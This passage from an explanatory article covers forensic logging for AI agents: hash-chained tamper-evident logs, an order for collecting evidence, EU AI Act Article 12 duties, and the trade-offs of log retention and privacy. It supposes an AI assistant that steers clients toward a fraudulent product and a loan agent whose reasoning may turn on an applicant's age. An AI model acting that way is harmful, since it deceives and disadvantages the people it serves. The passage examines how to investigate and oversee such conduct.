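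A log is also only useful if the lender can't secretly alter it. One safeguard is to store in each entry a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so that if an entry is changed, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it ran and adding a tamper-evident record took a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Hashes can't recover an event that the software never recorded. A lender that controls the whole log could also change an entry and recompute every hash after it, so someone outside the company should hold a signed copy of the latest hash.

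*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) adds an order for collecting evidence, starting with what disappears soonest. Hidden states and the key-value cache come first, because the hardware may overwrite them within one request. The assembled context, meaning the exact text the model received, comes next. Network traffic and running software follow, then logs and document stores, and finally the model's weights and training data.

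The assembled context can be more important to save than the hidden states, even though the hidden states disappear first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovering hidden states after an incident as largely aspirational without preparation. But a replay can regenerate them if the context was saved. Nobody can recover a lost context from the weights.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's framework divides investigations by what the investigator can access. In their example, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts and logs, the developer has the weights and training data, and the regulator has only the assistant's outputs and whatever the others hand over. By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, timestamped record that links each output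 to the model version, settings and documents behind it. They haven't yet tested their procedure on a collection of real investigations.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

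Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the main provision. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after release, and monitor how it operates in use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list related duties in other articles to keep the logs, document the system and report serious incidents.

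Article 12 doesn't mention a model's hidden reasoning, its internal states or the summaries an agent works from. aai-institute's *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, notes that the law gives no specific guidance on which data to record. An applicant's lawyer could argue that reasoning about someone's age belongs in the log because it is relevant to identifying a risk. The lender could reply that the loan file, the verdict and the time are enough. Technical standards might settle the question, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission had requested, and it covers quality management.

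### The case against keeping everything

An 800,000-token session takes up only 3.2 megabytes at four bytes per token, so storage is a weak reason not to keep the text. Logs can still become much larger than necessary if the software saves the entire context every time the agent calls its model. With 500 calls and an average context of 400,000 tokens, the log would reach 800 megabytes. But between compactions the context usually only grows, so the software can save each new piece of text once, along with every summary and a record of what each call included.

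Privacy is a stronger objection. A loan agent's activity log contains applicants' ages, incomes and savings, and the agent's reasoning may add guesses about their health or plans. The longer the lender keeps the log, the more people a leak could harm. Ezell and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details from incident reports and giving investigators fuller logs only when a case needs them. But the lender can't simply redact its only copy, because a replay needs the exact text, and an applicant's age may be the detail in dispute.

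Deleting logs after a fixed time limits the harm from a leak, but the evidence may be gone before anyone complains. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. The rejected applicant complained after six months, and an ordinary loan decision would not have triggered the longer period. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest a longer initial period for higher-risk uses, such as helping people make financial decisions.

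Some customers have contracts under which the AI company stores none of their data unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting who can get such contracts. A lender with such a contract can still keep its own copy of everything it sends and receives, but that won't include the model's hidden reasoning if the AI company doesn't show it to customers. If the sentence about retirement appeared only in that reasoning, it would be lost once the AI company deleted it.
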